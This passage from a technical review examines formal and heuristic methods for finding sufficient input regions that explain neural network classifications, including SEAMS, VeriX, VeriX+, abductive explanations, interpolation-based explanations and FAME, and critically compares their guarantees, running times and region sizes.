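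Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, build the check into the search. Their method, SEAMS, gradually adjusts a mask so that the network's output on the masked image stays close to the original output. It fills the removed areas with a mixture of a distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same photograph, which avoids large black areas. This fill still contains traces of the original scene, and they claim sufficiency only for images composed with it. They also do not prove that the masks are the smallest possible. SEAMS often found different regions for different architectures, and these regions preserved the output about equally well.

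### When the sufficient pixels make no sense

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) present the strongest challenge to the out-of-distribution argument in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They applied sufficient input subsets to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes, and kept only the 5% of pixels that the search removed last, about 51 pixels on a blank background. One of their networks, ResNet20, classified these images with 92.48% accuracy, compared with 92.52% on full images and 10% on random 5% subsets, which is no better than guessing. Four people classified 5% subsets correctly 19.2% of the time.

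On ImageNet, a faster version of the search found that Inception-v3 needed an average of only 9.14% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the borders. In an image of a pizza, they were concentrated on the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and in an image of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. Sahoo and colleagues would attribute it to running the network on images unlike its training data. To tell these explanations apart, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the pixel subsets, so that sparse images were no longer unfamiliar. A ResNet20 trained and tested on 5% subsets reached 92.49% accuracy, compared with 50.25% for one trained and tested on random subsets. Inception-v3, trained on 10%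 subsets of ImageNet images, reached 71.4%, close to its usual 77.5%. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that help identify the class.

But retraining has its own problem, because the shape of a mask can reveal the class even if the pixels inside it do not, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows. Carter and colleagues chose their pixels to support the first network's prediction, which was usually correct, so a new network could learn which positions are typically kept for each class. Random subsets don't control for this, because their positions are unrelated to the class.

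Another result from the same paper complicates their reading. One ResNet18 classified the 5% subsets found with it at 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from different starting weights, reached only 25.8% on the same subsets. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that networks learn to rely on different patterns. But there are more than 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so the search could equally be finding arrangements that happen to trigger one particular network.

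So it remains unsettled how far the original networks use these pixels when given a whole photograph. But the experiments do undermine the habit of judging an explanation by its appearance. SMUG's maps tend to look tidier than those of Integrated Gradients, which Sahoo and colleagues count in their favour. Yet if a network recognises pizza by the plate and the table, a faithful map should highlight them, and a neat outline of the pizza would be wrong.

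### How reliable are the gradient scores?

Every part of a SMUG mask depends on which neurons Integrated Gradients selects. If it selects the wrong ones, the solver finds the smallest region that preserves the wrong activity. The attributions add up to the change in the score, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that any method with this property trivially passes a test for it. The attributions can have the right total even if the method divides it badly among the neurons.

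More demanding tests give mixed results. *H-Sets* (2026) reports one that repeatedly replaces a random group of pixels with baseline values and correlates the change in the network's output with the group's average attribution. A perfect match would score 1. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored effectively zero with both networks tested (−0.017 and −0.016). The paper promotes a competing method, but that method scored no higher than 0.009 on the first network, though it reached 0.251 on the second. When nearly every method scores about zero, the test itself may be at fault. Replacing random groups of pixels also produces the same kind of unnatural image as before, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that such tests are sensitive to the size of the removed pieces and to what replaces them.

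SMUG scores neurons instead of pixels, so a closer comparison is *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which scores 116 internal features of a language model and then changes them directly to measure their effects. In its two set-ups, Integrated Gradients scores correlated at about 0.26 and 0.28 with the size of the effect, but not significantly with its direction. The result may not carry over to SMUG, because a language model differs greatly from the first layer of an image classifier. But SMUG selects only neurons with positive attributions, so it needs the direction to be right as well as the size.

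Visual prominence may also cause errors. A first-layer neuron's attribution scales with its activation, so strong edges and colours tend to score higher. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that the scores of popular attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, depend on how salient a feature is rather than how much information it carries about the class. It revisits a well-known case in which an explanation method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark did occur mainly with one class, but it might have scored highly just because it was conspicuous, so the highlight doesn't prove, as many researchers thought, that such methods can expose what a network has learned.

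The same idea could provide a stronger test of SMUG than LSC does. One could train a network on pictures in which a watermark identifies the class, and a second on pictures in which it appears equally often in every class. SMUG's masks should include the watermark for the first network and leave it out for the second.

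## How can a solver prove that a region is sufficient?

SMUG's proof covers selected neurons in the first layer and leaves open which class the network gives the masked image. A sufficient region comes with a proof about the class itself. To get that proof, the solver looks for an exception, an input that keeps the region's values but gets a different class. Written out for a region S of an input x, the query asks for a second input x′ such that:

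- x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S
- x′ᵢ lies within its allowed range for every feature i outside S
- the scores of x′ satisfy the full encoding of the network
- some other class scores at least as high as the original one

As before, an "unsatisfiable" answer proves that S is sufficient.

Checking a region the user has already picked is easier than the minimal-mask search on which Z3 failed. That search needed a 0-or-1 unknown for each pixel because the solver had to choose the mask. Here the only unknowns are the values of the freed features. Any tool that verifies neural networks can answer the query. But the solver checks only one region at a time, so something else has to decide which regions to try.

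### From decision diagrams to solver queries

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) computed minimal sufficient regions for Bayesian networks rather than neural networks. These classifiers calculate the probability of a class from a list of features. The method converts each classifier into a decision diagram, a chart of questions that leads to the same decisions, and extracts the regions from the diagram. The conversion is NP-hard, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

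One of their classifiers guesses the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 minimal sufficient regions, the smallest of which contain nine votes. In a test much like the zero-baseline one, they also found that only three of this member's seven yes-votes must stay for the prediction to hold if the others switch to no. The nine no-votes already match the baseline, so they don't add to the count, just as black pixels don't add to the size of a zero-baseline mask.

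*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) replaced the diagram with solver queries. The method only needs the model to be written as constraints, so it also works for ReLU networks.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Their basic method is a deletion search. It starts with every feature held, tries to free each one in turn, and asks the solver for an exception. If none exists, the feature stays free. Otherwise the search holds it again and moves on. In the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), the result depends on the order:

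| Step | Starting with x1 | Starting with x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free x1: no exception, so x1 stays free | Free x2: no exception, so x2 stays free |
| 2 | Free x2 as well: (0, 0, 1) scores −0.5, so hold x2 | Free x1 as well: (0, 0, 1) scores −0.5, so hold x1 |
| 3 | Free x3 as well: (1, 1, 0) scores −0.5, so hold x3 | Free x3 as well: (1, 1, 0) scores −0.5, so hold x3 |
| Result | {x2, x3} | {x1, x3} |

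The search can free x1 or x2, but not both. If only x2 falls, h2 shrinks, but h1 (the larger of 0 and 2x1 − 2x2) turns on and grows twice as fast. If only x1 falls, h1 stays off and h2 doesn't change. If both fall together, h2 shrinks and h1 stays off, so nothing offsets the drop in h2. Testing each feature separately would therefore wrongly suggest that both can be freed. Each query has to free the new feature along with all the features already freed.

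One pass over the features is enough to reach a minimal region. The search holds a feature only if it has found an exception that changes just that feature and the ones already free. That exception remains possible when later steps free more features, so every held feature is still necessary at the end. An input with 784 features therefore needs only 784 queries.

The region may still not be the smallest possible. Shih and colleagues give an example in which a classifier admits a student who has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. Experience and grades together are sufficient, and so are the other two features plus either experience or grades. A deletion search that frees experience first ends with three features, because it can no longer reach the two-feature region. A search that first frees the exam result and first-time status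 ends with two.

### How large are the regions?

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They compared Yices, the best of four SMT solvers in their earlier trials, with the mixed-integer solver CPLEX. CPLEX averaged less than a second per region on every dataset. Yices averaged up to five seconds and failed to finish one dataset within the half-hour limit. Their table has exceptions to their claim that CPLEX was consistently faster. On the voting data, for example, Yices averaged 0.04 seconds and CPLEX 0.13.

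The minimal regions contained 60.5% of the features on average. For one input, a single feature out of 14 was sufficient, while for some others no feature could be freed. The search for minimum regions ran out of time on three datasets. On the nine where both searches finished, minimum regions averaged 52.6% of the features and minimal regions about 58%, so the extra search reduced the regions by only about six percentage points.

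Images were much harder. For networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, CPLEX took about 53 seconds to find a minimal region. The SMT solvers couldn't explain any of the images within an hour, and no solver found a minimum region in that time. The minimal regions contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500 of 784.

The search order also affected where these pixels were. A search from the top left to the bottom right freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave different regions with equally valid proofs. Someone who saw only the first region might conclude that the network relies on the bottom of the digit, when the location mostly reflects the search order. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest trying several orders to find a region that people can interpret more easily. That is reasonable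 for presentation, but it means choosing among valid explanations partly by how they look.

They also trained four networks on the congressional voting data and explained the same Republican's classification. The minimal regions had three to five votes, compared with at least nine for Shih and colleagues' classifier. The researchers suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But a small region shows only that a few votes determine the network's decision, which could equally mean that the network ignores useful information.

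### Why every sufficient region overlaps every contrastive reason

In the three-input network, the minimal contrastive reasons (sets of features that can flip the prediction) are {x3} and {x1, x2}. The two minimal sufficient regions, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, each include at least one feature from every minimal contrastive reason.

A region is sufficient exactly when the features outside it can't flip the prediction. This means it must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason, which is a set of features that can flip the prediction when all of them are free to change. For example, if {x1, x2} is a contrastive reason, a region that contains neither feature leaves both free to flip the prediction, so it isn't sufficient. A region that shares a feature with every contrastive reason is sufficient because it never leaves all the features of one free.

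A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove the general theorem that the minimal sufficient regions are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. Their proof applies a 1980s result by Raymond Reiter, who studied how to diagnose faults in a system from its logical description. The theorem requires the sufficient regions and the contrastive reasons to use the same allowed values for the freed features.

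It follows that a feature belongs to every sufficient region exactly when changing it alone can flip the prediction, as changing x3 can. It also follows that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient region exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive reason, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a separate result. A single minimal region therefore can't show that the features outside it are irrelevant. For example, the region {x2, x3} leaves out x1, but x1 still matters because lowering it together with x2 can flip the prediction.

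The theorem also explains how Ignatiev and colleagues searched for minimum regions in 2018. Their algorithm collects sets of features that can flip the prediction and repeatedly tests the smallest region that contains at least one feature from each set. In the example, it starts with the empty region, and the solver might return (0, 0, 1), which changes x1 and x2. The next region must contain one of these, so the algorithm tries {x1}. The solver might then return (1, 1, 0), which changes only x3. A sufficient region must therefore contain x3 and at least one of x1 and x2, so it needs at least two features. The algorithm tries {x1, x3}, finds no exception and stops with a minimum region.

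*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that although finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, modern optimisation solvers can do it in practice, and that this is often more efficient than searching for minimum regions directly.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) says that a correction from Polaris can be turned into a sufficient region by holding fixed every feature the correction leaves unchanged, plus one of those it changes. This works only if no smaller group of the changed features can flip the prediction, which Polaris doesn't guarantee because it minimises distance. In the earlier example, Polaris changed x2 and x3, but holding x1 and x2 fixed is not sufficient because changing x3 alone can flip the prediction.

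### Limiting how far the freed features can move

The regions so far allow each freed feature to take any value in its range. For a digit image, this includes every pattern of black, grey and white in the freed pixels, and most of these look nothing like a digit. Text has a similar problem, because a network represents each word as a list of numbers and most such lists don't correspond to any word.

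La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, therefore let each freed word's numbers vary only within a radius epsilon, or within a set based on its k nearest words. Larger values of epsilon or k gave larger explanations, and at some values of epsilon the search timed out. In one example, every explanation at a radius of 0.05 had to include the name "Derrida", which they describe as decision bias. By the hitting-set theorem, changing that word's numbers alone, within that radius, was enough to flip the prediction.

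The choice of radius can completely change the answer, even in the three-input network:

| Radius | Minimal contrastive reasons | Minimal sufficient regions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | none | the empty set |
| From 0.25 to just below 0.5 | {x1, x2, x3} | {x1}, {x2} and {x3} |
| From 0.5 to 1 | {x3} and {x1, x2} | {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} |

At a radius of 0.3, flipping the prediction requires lowering all three features, so holding any one of them fixed prevents the flip. Even x1 alone is sufficient, although at the original input h1 is off and x1 contributes nothing to the score.

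### VeriX

Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX, applies deletion search to images, letting each freed pixel change only within a set radius. It can also explain networks that output a number, by requiring the output to stay within a chosen distance of its original value. It checks each region with a verifier called Marabou. The search finds a counterexample for every pixel it holds fixed, so VeriX needs no extra computation to produce a set of changed images with different predictions.

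Wu and colleagues use "optimal" to mean minimal rather than minimum. To get smaller regions, they free the least sensitive pixels first. They measure sensitivity by changing each pixel separately and recording how much the network's confidence falls. For digits, they invert the pixel's brightness, because setting it to zero would not change the black background.

The MNIST test used a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons and a radius of 5% of the brightness range. The regions averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 when VeriX freed pixels in random order. Each region took about three minutes to compute. On photographs of traffic signs, the radius was only 0.5%, and the regions averaged 357 of 1,024 pixels, compared with 384 for a random order. Because the radii differ, these figures don't show which network relies on more of the image.

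The final region is sufficient even if the verifier can't resolve every query. When it returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the pixel fixed, so the region may contain pixels that a better verifier could have freed. When Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou's full search with bound propagation, the average MNIST region grew from 181 to 331 pixels. The traffic-sign regions grew only from 357 to 385, which they attribute to the smaller radius. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces VeriX+, a successor designed to find smaller regions in less time.

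### What a 5% guarantee leaves out

For one image of a 0, Wu and colleagues plotted which pixels VeriX could free at different radii. It could free fewer pixels at 10% than at 5%, and fewer still at 100%. At 1%, it could free all of them, leaving an empty region. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a radius is difficult and suggest showing users this kind of map so that they can pick one themselves. The map is more informative than any single region because it also shows how much the region depends on the radius.

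At a radius of 5%, a black pixel can only become very dark grey, and a white pixel can't become black. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover blanking out the pixels outside the region or replacing them with a different background. The solver hasn't proved that the rest of the image doesn't matter, though a user who sees a highlighted region might assume it has.

The limit also affects what the highlighted pixels mean. Wu and colleagues observe that VeriX often keeps parts of the black background in digit images. They suggest that, to recognise a 2, the network has to check that certain pixels aren't white, because white strokes there could make it a 0 or a 3. This may be right, but at a radius of 5% the solver never tests white strokes on a black background. It keeps a background pixel because a combination of faint changes, including one to that pixel, can flip the prediction. The region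 may therefore show more about the network's sensitivity to small disturbances than about the shapes it recognises.

The same caution applies to the comparison with Anchors, a method that uses sampling to find features that almost always preserve the prediction. Wu and colleagues took the Anchors explanations for 100 digits and placed each on 1,000 other images from the dataset. Only 37 of the explanations preserved the prediction every time. VeriX scores 100% in the table, but that score comes from its guarantee for small changes. Replacing the background can change a pixel completely, so VeriX's regions might not have done better on the same test.

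Wu and colleagues also explained a network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway. They say a 5% radius suggests that the estimate will remain acceptable under modest changes, such as a difference in brightness due to the weather. But the proof assumes that every pixel in the region keeps its exact value, and a change in the weather would alter those pixels too. To cover such a change, the verifier would have to let the whole image vary, which amounts to proving that the empty region is sufficient.

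### From fixed values to ranges

A sufficient region normally applies only to inputs that match the held features exactly. In the three-input network, holding x2 = x3 = 1 doesn't guarantee the prediction when x2 = 0.99. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee by letting each held feature take a range of values. It shows that this doesn't affect which features belong to the sufficient regions or contrastive reasons, so the hitting-set theorem still applies.

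In the example, with x1 free, x2 and x3 can both vary between 0.75 and 1 as long as they aren't both exactly 0.75. If the search instead widens the range of x3 first, with x2 fixed at 1, x3 can take any value above 0.5, but x2 then can't be lowered at all. The ranges depend on the order in which the search widens them, just as the regions depend on the order in a deletion search.

Ranges also can't describe how one feature compensates for another. With x1 free, class A is guaranteed exactly when x2 + x3 is greater than 1.5. On a plot of x2 against x3, the points that satisfy this condition form a triangle with an area of 0.125. The largest box that fits inside it has half that area.

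### Conditions based on active neurons

Switch patterns are one way to find these more general conditions. Prophecy, a tool from *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), looks for patterns of on and off neurons that guarantee a given output. Each neuron in the pattern adds a linear inequality, as in Polaris, provided the pattern also fixes the earlier neurons that neuron depends on. Fixing fewer neurons makes the condition more general, but a solver then has to check that the guarantee still holds.

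At (1, 1, 1), h1 is off and h2 is on. This pattern alone doesn't guarantee class A, because it also includes (1, 1, 0.2), which scores −0.3. Adding the requirement that the network predicts A gives x1 ≤ x2 and x2 + x3 > 1.5. We can then drop the condition on h1, because turning h1 on can only raise the score. That leaves x2 + x3 > 1.5, the triangle described above. Unlike a list of pixels, this condition applies to many inputs at once, so it describes part of the class.

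### Extracting a condition from the proof

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) gets similar conditions directly from a solver's proof. It defines a space explanation as any formula about the input that guarantees a given class. A sufficient region is a simple case, where the formula lists the values of the features held fixed.

Their method starts with two statements that can't both be true. The first gives the exact values of the original input. The second contains the network's encoding, the range of each feature and the claim that the class is different. A technique called Craig interpolation uses the proof of the contradiction to build a third formula, the interpolant, with three properties:

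- it follows from the first statement
- it contradicts the second
- it uses only variables that appear in both, which here are the input features

The first property means that the interpolant covers the original input. The second means that every input it covers gets the same class.

In the three-input network, if the class isn't A, then h1 + h2 is at most 0.5. Since h1 is never negative and h2 is never less than x2 + x3 − 1, x2 + x3 is then at most 1.5. But at the original input, x2 + x3 is 2. One valid interpolant stays close to the original values by requiring x2 + x3 ≥ 2. The weakest that this proof allows requires only x2 + x3 > 1.5. Labbaf and colleagues offer several interpolation algorithms that differ in which interpolant they produce.

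A different proof can give a different condition. Because h1 is the larger of 0 and 2x1 − 2x2, it is also at least x1 − x2. Adding this to the lower limit on h2 cancels x2 and gives the condition x1 + x3 > 1.5, which also guarantees class A. Joining the two conditions with "or" covers more inputs, but still not (1, 0, 0), which the network also assigns to class A. An input that fails the combined condition may therefore still belong to class A.

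### Speed and readability

Interpolation needs only one solver call, which is relatively easy because every input feature has a fixed value. Labbaf and colleagues tested it on a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical features. Interpolation took an average of 0.04 seconds per explanation. Finding a minimal sufficient region took 13 calls and 0.08 seconds, and widening that region into a box raised the averages to about 40 calls and 0.53 seconds. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, interpolation took about ten seconds.

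However, the formulas can be hard to read. The heart-attack explanations averaged 51 inequalities, compared with about eight for the minimal sufficient regions. Removing every unnecessary inequality reduced the average to 6.4 but took about eight seconds per explanation. For the digit classifier, the formulas averaged between 209 and more than 67,000 inequalities, depending on the algorithm. The same simplification didn't finish within the two-hour limit for that dataset.

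Labbaf and colleagues' claim that their explanations are more general than existing ones depends on the starting point. When they started from the original input, neither the interpolants nor the boxes consistently contained the other, so each could cover inputs that the other missed. When they started from a box, the interpolant contained the whole box and extended beyond it.

The paper also tests a more focused version that fixes all but a few chosen features and looks for a relationship among those few. For one patient, it showed that the network predicts high risk at older ages and lower blood pressures. The link to age is unsurprising, but doctors usually associate heart disease with high blood pressure, not low. The proof guarantees that the network follows this rule when the patient's other features stay fixed. It doesn't show whether the rule is medically sound or would still apply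 if those features changed.

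## How large a network can verified methods handle?

A deletion search queries a verifier many times, so its running time is roughly the number of queries multiplied by the time per query. The time per query depends mainly on the network, and the number of queries depends mainly on the input. Freeing pixels one at a time in a 32 × 32 image takes 1,024 queries, however small the network is. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of search on a traffic-sign classifier with about 600,000 weights. It took an average of 23,504 seconds (about six and a half hours) per image, or about 23 seconds per query.

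Newer methods reduce one or both of these numbers. Some test many pixels in one query, and others replace the network with something easier to check.

### Why these methods don't look for the minimum

One query per feature is enough to find a minimal region, but not a minimum one. Finding a minimum region requires checking whether there is a set of at most k features such that the prediction stays the same for every allowed setting of the others. Questions that combine "there is" and "for every" in this way belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which is thought to be harder than NP. Bassan, Eliav and Gur placed the search for a minimum region over a neighbourhood in this class.

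A faster verifier helps much more with minimal regions than with minimum ones, because the search for a minimum might have to consider a huge number of candidate regions even if every query took no time. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* describes finding the minimum as often too computationally demanding to be useful in practice.

In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments on small tables of data, minimal regions were only slightly larger than the smallest possible ones. The difference for images is unknown because their searches for the smallest possible regions ran out of time.

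### Choosing which pixels to free first

The order in which a deletion search tries to free pixels affects how many it can free. VeriX ranked pixels in digit images by inverting each one and measuring the effect, although its proofs cover only small changes. Its successor, VeriX+, lets one pixel at a time vary within the perturbation radius that the proof covers and uses bound propagation to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score. The search first tries to free the pixels with the highest lower bounds, because changing them is least likely to change the prediction.

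We can do the same for the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1:

- If only x1 moves, h1 stays at 0 and h2 stays at 1, so the lower limit on the score is 0.5.
- If only x2 moves, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so the lower limit is −0.5.
- If only x3 moves, h1 stays at 0 and h2 lies between 0 and 1, so the lower limit is −0.5.

The search would free x1 first and end with {x2, x3}. The limit for x2 is too pessimistic because simple bound propagation doesn't account for h1 rising whenever h2 falls. This doesn't affect the proof here, since the limits determine only the order of the search and the verifier still checks each decision.

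The new order cut the average region from 569.0 to 355.8 of the 1,024 pixels on traffic signs, but only from 105.7 to 100.8 of the 784 pixels on handwritten digits.

### Testing pixels in groups

VeriX+ also saves queries by trying to free half of the pixels at once. If the verifier proves that this is safe, a single query frees hundreds of pixels. If not, VeriX+ splits the half into two smaller groups and tries again. It still follows the original order, so it should find the same region as a search that frees one pixel at a time.

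This works best when the region is small, because one query can then free a long run of pixels. If no pixel can be freed, every group test fails and the search takes longer than before, needing 1,535 checks for 1,024 pixels.

A third change speeds up the individual checks. To prove that a digit's class can't change, the verifier may have to rule out nine other digits separately. VeriX+ starts with whichever of the nine the network assigns the highest probability. If a change to that digit is possible, the check has failed and VeriX+ can skip the rest.

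The table shows the effect of adding each change in turn on two convolutional networks, with a radius of 5% for digits and 1% for traffic signs.

| | Digits: pixels kept | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels kept | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 105.7 | 439.2 | 569.0 | 1,897.6 |
| Likeliest other class first | 105.7 | 398.9 | 569.0 | 1,312.7 |
| Pixels tested in groups | 105.7 | 46.3 | 569.0 | 394.0 |
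| New pixel order | 100.8 | 42.0 | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| QuickXplain instead of simple halving | 100.6 | 47.4 | 355.3 | 330.1 |

VeriX+ adapted QuickXplain, the older algorithm in the last row. When QuickXplain can't free the first half of a group, it tries the second half before splitting either, so it can depart from the original order. With VeriX's old order, QuickXplain reduced the traffic-sign regions from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels. With the new order, it reduced them by only half a pixel on average and took about 30% longer.

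In a separate comparison on traffic signs, QuickXplain needed 559 checks per image, or about one for every two pixels. An earlier halving method, which restarts its search whenever it finds a pixel it must keep, needed 4,040.

### How small are these networks?

The networks used for these results are tiny. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the VeriX+ paper, lists their layers. The fully connected digit network has two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and about 8,000 weights. Each of the two convolutional networks in the table has two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 20 ReLUs.

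The lists show no activation function after the convolutions. If there is none, the convolutional layers are purely linear and each network has only 20 ReLUs, fewer than the 32 in the digit classifier on which Z3 struggled. If the lists omit the ReLUs, the digit network has 840 and the traffic-sign network has 1,116. In either case, VeriX+ shows that a better search can make verified explanations much faster to compute on small networks, but it does not show that they work on large ones.

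The regions are always sufficient but may not be minimal, because VeriX+, like VeriX, keeps a pixel whenever the verifier returns no answer for it. The size of a region therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues reduce the time per query by checking a smaller, "abstract" version of the network. They look for neurons that behave alike, such as sigmoid neurons whose outputs are all close to 1. They remove these neurons and add the range of their possible effects to the next layer. The abstract network therefore gives a range for each class's score that always contains the true score.

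If the predicted class's lowest score is at least as high as every other class's highest score, the region is sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive.

In the three-input network, suppose we remove h1 and record only its range. To test the region {x2, x3}, we let x1 vary. Varying x1 never turns h1 on, so h1's range is 0. The score is 0.5, and the abstract network proves that the region is sufficient.

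To test {x1, x3}, we let x2 vary, so h1 ranges from 0 to 2. The abstract network does not preserve the fact that h1 is high exactly when h2 is low, so at x2 = 0 it allows a score as low as −0.5, and the check fails. The method then runs the original network on (1, 0, 1) and gets a score of 1.5, which is still class A. Since the abstraction caused the failure, the method restores h1 and tests the region again, and this time the check succeeds. If the original network had changed class, the method would have concluded that x2 must stay fixed.

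In the experiments, the search starts with 10% of the neurons and restores another 10% whenever it needs more precision. On the traffic-sign network, queries took an average of 1.89 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.68 seconds with 90%. The weight counts in this table are estimates based on the published layer dimensions.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate weights | 400,000 | 4.2 million | 600,000 |
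| Perturbation radius | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Seconds per image, full network | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| Seconds per image, with abstraction | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |

These savings are between 36% and 56%. Bassan and colleagues also report much smaller regions, such as 204 pixels instead of 409 for digits, when both methods are stopped after 100 seconds. They prove that both methods reach the same region if left to finish, so the smaller regions show only that abstraction gets there sooner.

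The digit network has seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, which suits the method because many sigmoid neurons can be close to their maximum at once. When Bassan and colleagues used ReLUs instead and stopped after 20 seconds, the regions averaged 380 pixels with abstraction and 440 without it, a much smaller gap than with sigmoids.

Whether the final regions are minimal also depends on the verifier. For large networks, it usually calculates an outer bound on the possible outputs, not the exact set. If that bound is too loose, then even after the method has restored every neuron, the verifier may fail to prove that a pixel can be freed. The region would still be sufficient, but it might not be minimal.

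The radius can affect a region's size more than the method does. On images of digits, increasing the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 enlarged the average region from 59 to 219 pixels. Two methods are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same radius.

Verification is also slower than sampling. Anchors, the sampling method, took about half a second per digit, while a verified region took two minutes. But only 25% of the regions Anchors found for digits were actually sufficient, and on CIFAR-10 only 3% were.

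### Freeing many pixels from one calculation

Group testing still needs a new query for each group. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates which pixels can be freed together. Inputs that each pass an individual test can't always be freed together, as with x1 and x2 in the deletion search.

FAME uses CROWN, a kind of bound propagation that passes linear formulas through the network instead of fixed limits. This preserves some of the connections between neurons. If c is the predicted class and i is another class, CROWN finds a linear formula that limits how far i can get ahead of c:

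fᵢ(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ Wᵢ · x′ + wᵢ

Let bᵢ be the value of the right-hand side at the original input. It has to be negative, or FAME can't free anything. Moving feature j within its radius can raise the right-hand side by at most some amount cᵢⱼ. Because the formula is linear, the amounts for different features simply add up. FAME can therefore free all the features in a set A together if, for every other class i,

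bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0, where the sum covers every j in A

Boumazouza and colleagues call this test an abstract batch certificate.

For the three-input network with a radius of 0.3, class A's opponent leads by 0.5 − h1 − h2. Since h1 is never negative and h2 is never less than x2 + x3 − 1, this lead is at most 1.5 − x2 − x3. At (1, 1, 1), this upper bound is −0.5, so it can rise by 0.5 before reaching zero. Freeing x1 doesn't change the bound because x1 isn't in the formula, while freeing x2 or x3 raises it by 0.3. FAME can free x1 and x2 together, but also freeing x3 would bring the increase to 0.6, which is too much. This leaves the region {x3}, which is minimal at this radius.

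When there are several other classes, each has its own budget, and finding the largest set of features that fits all the budgets is NP-hard. FAME instead chooses features greedily. It calculates the share of each budget that freeing a feature would use, then frees the feature whose largest share is smallest.

In the paper's example, two classes have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing the first feature uses 2 and 8 of these budgets, the second 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. The third uses at most 30% of either budget, so FAME frees it first. It can then free the first feature too, but adding the second would bring the first class's total to 12, over its budget of 10. In the first round of tests on digits and traffic signs, this shortcut kept on average fewer than nine pixels more than an exact solver and ran about 9 to 12 times faster.

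CROWN's limits become looser when more pixels can change at once, so FAME calculates them only for inputs in which at most m pixels have changed. This is enough if FAME frees no more than m pixels at a time. It tries different values of m, frees the largest batch it finds, recalculates the limits and repeats. When it can't free another batch, it uses CROWN to test the remaining pixels individually.

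The resulting region is sufficient, but it may still include unnecessary pixels that CROWN failed to free. An optional second stage passes the region to VeriX+, which uses an exact verifier to look for them.

### Is FAME better than VeriX+?

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the two methods on VeriX+'s digit and traffic-sign networks, at the same radii as before. Each cell gives the average number of pixels kept and the time in seconds.

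| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9) | 225.1 (8.8) | 224.4 (13.7) |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7) | 122.1 (5.6) | 113.5 (33.8) |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2) | 332.7 (5.3) | 332.7 (9.3) |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0) | 322.4 (7.4) | 322.4 (138.1) |

FAME was faster on all four networks. The paper highlights the last row, where FAME took 7.42 seconds to find a region of 322.42 pixels, while VeriX+ took 185.03 seconds to find one of 338.28. That 25-fold speed-up is for FAME's first stage only, which doesn't check that the region is minimal. Adding the exact stage raises the total to 138 seconds, about a quarter less than VeriX+. The exact stage didn't reduce the average region in this case, so its only benefit was evidence that the region was minimal.

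The claim that FAME "consistently" produces smaller regions is wrong for the fully connected traffic-sign network, where its regions were about 19 pixels larger. The average region for that network also grew from 243 pixels after one round of freeing pixels to 333 after further rounds, although more rounds should only free more pixels. The paper doesn't explain the increase.

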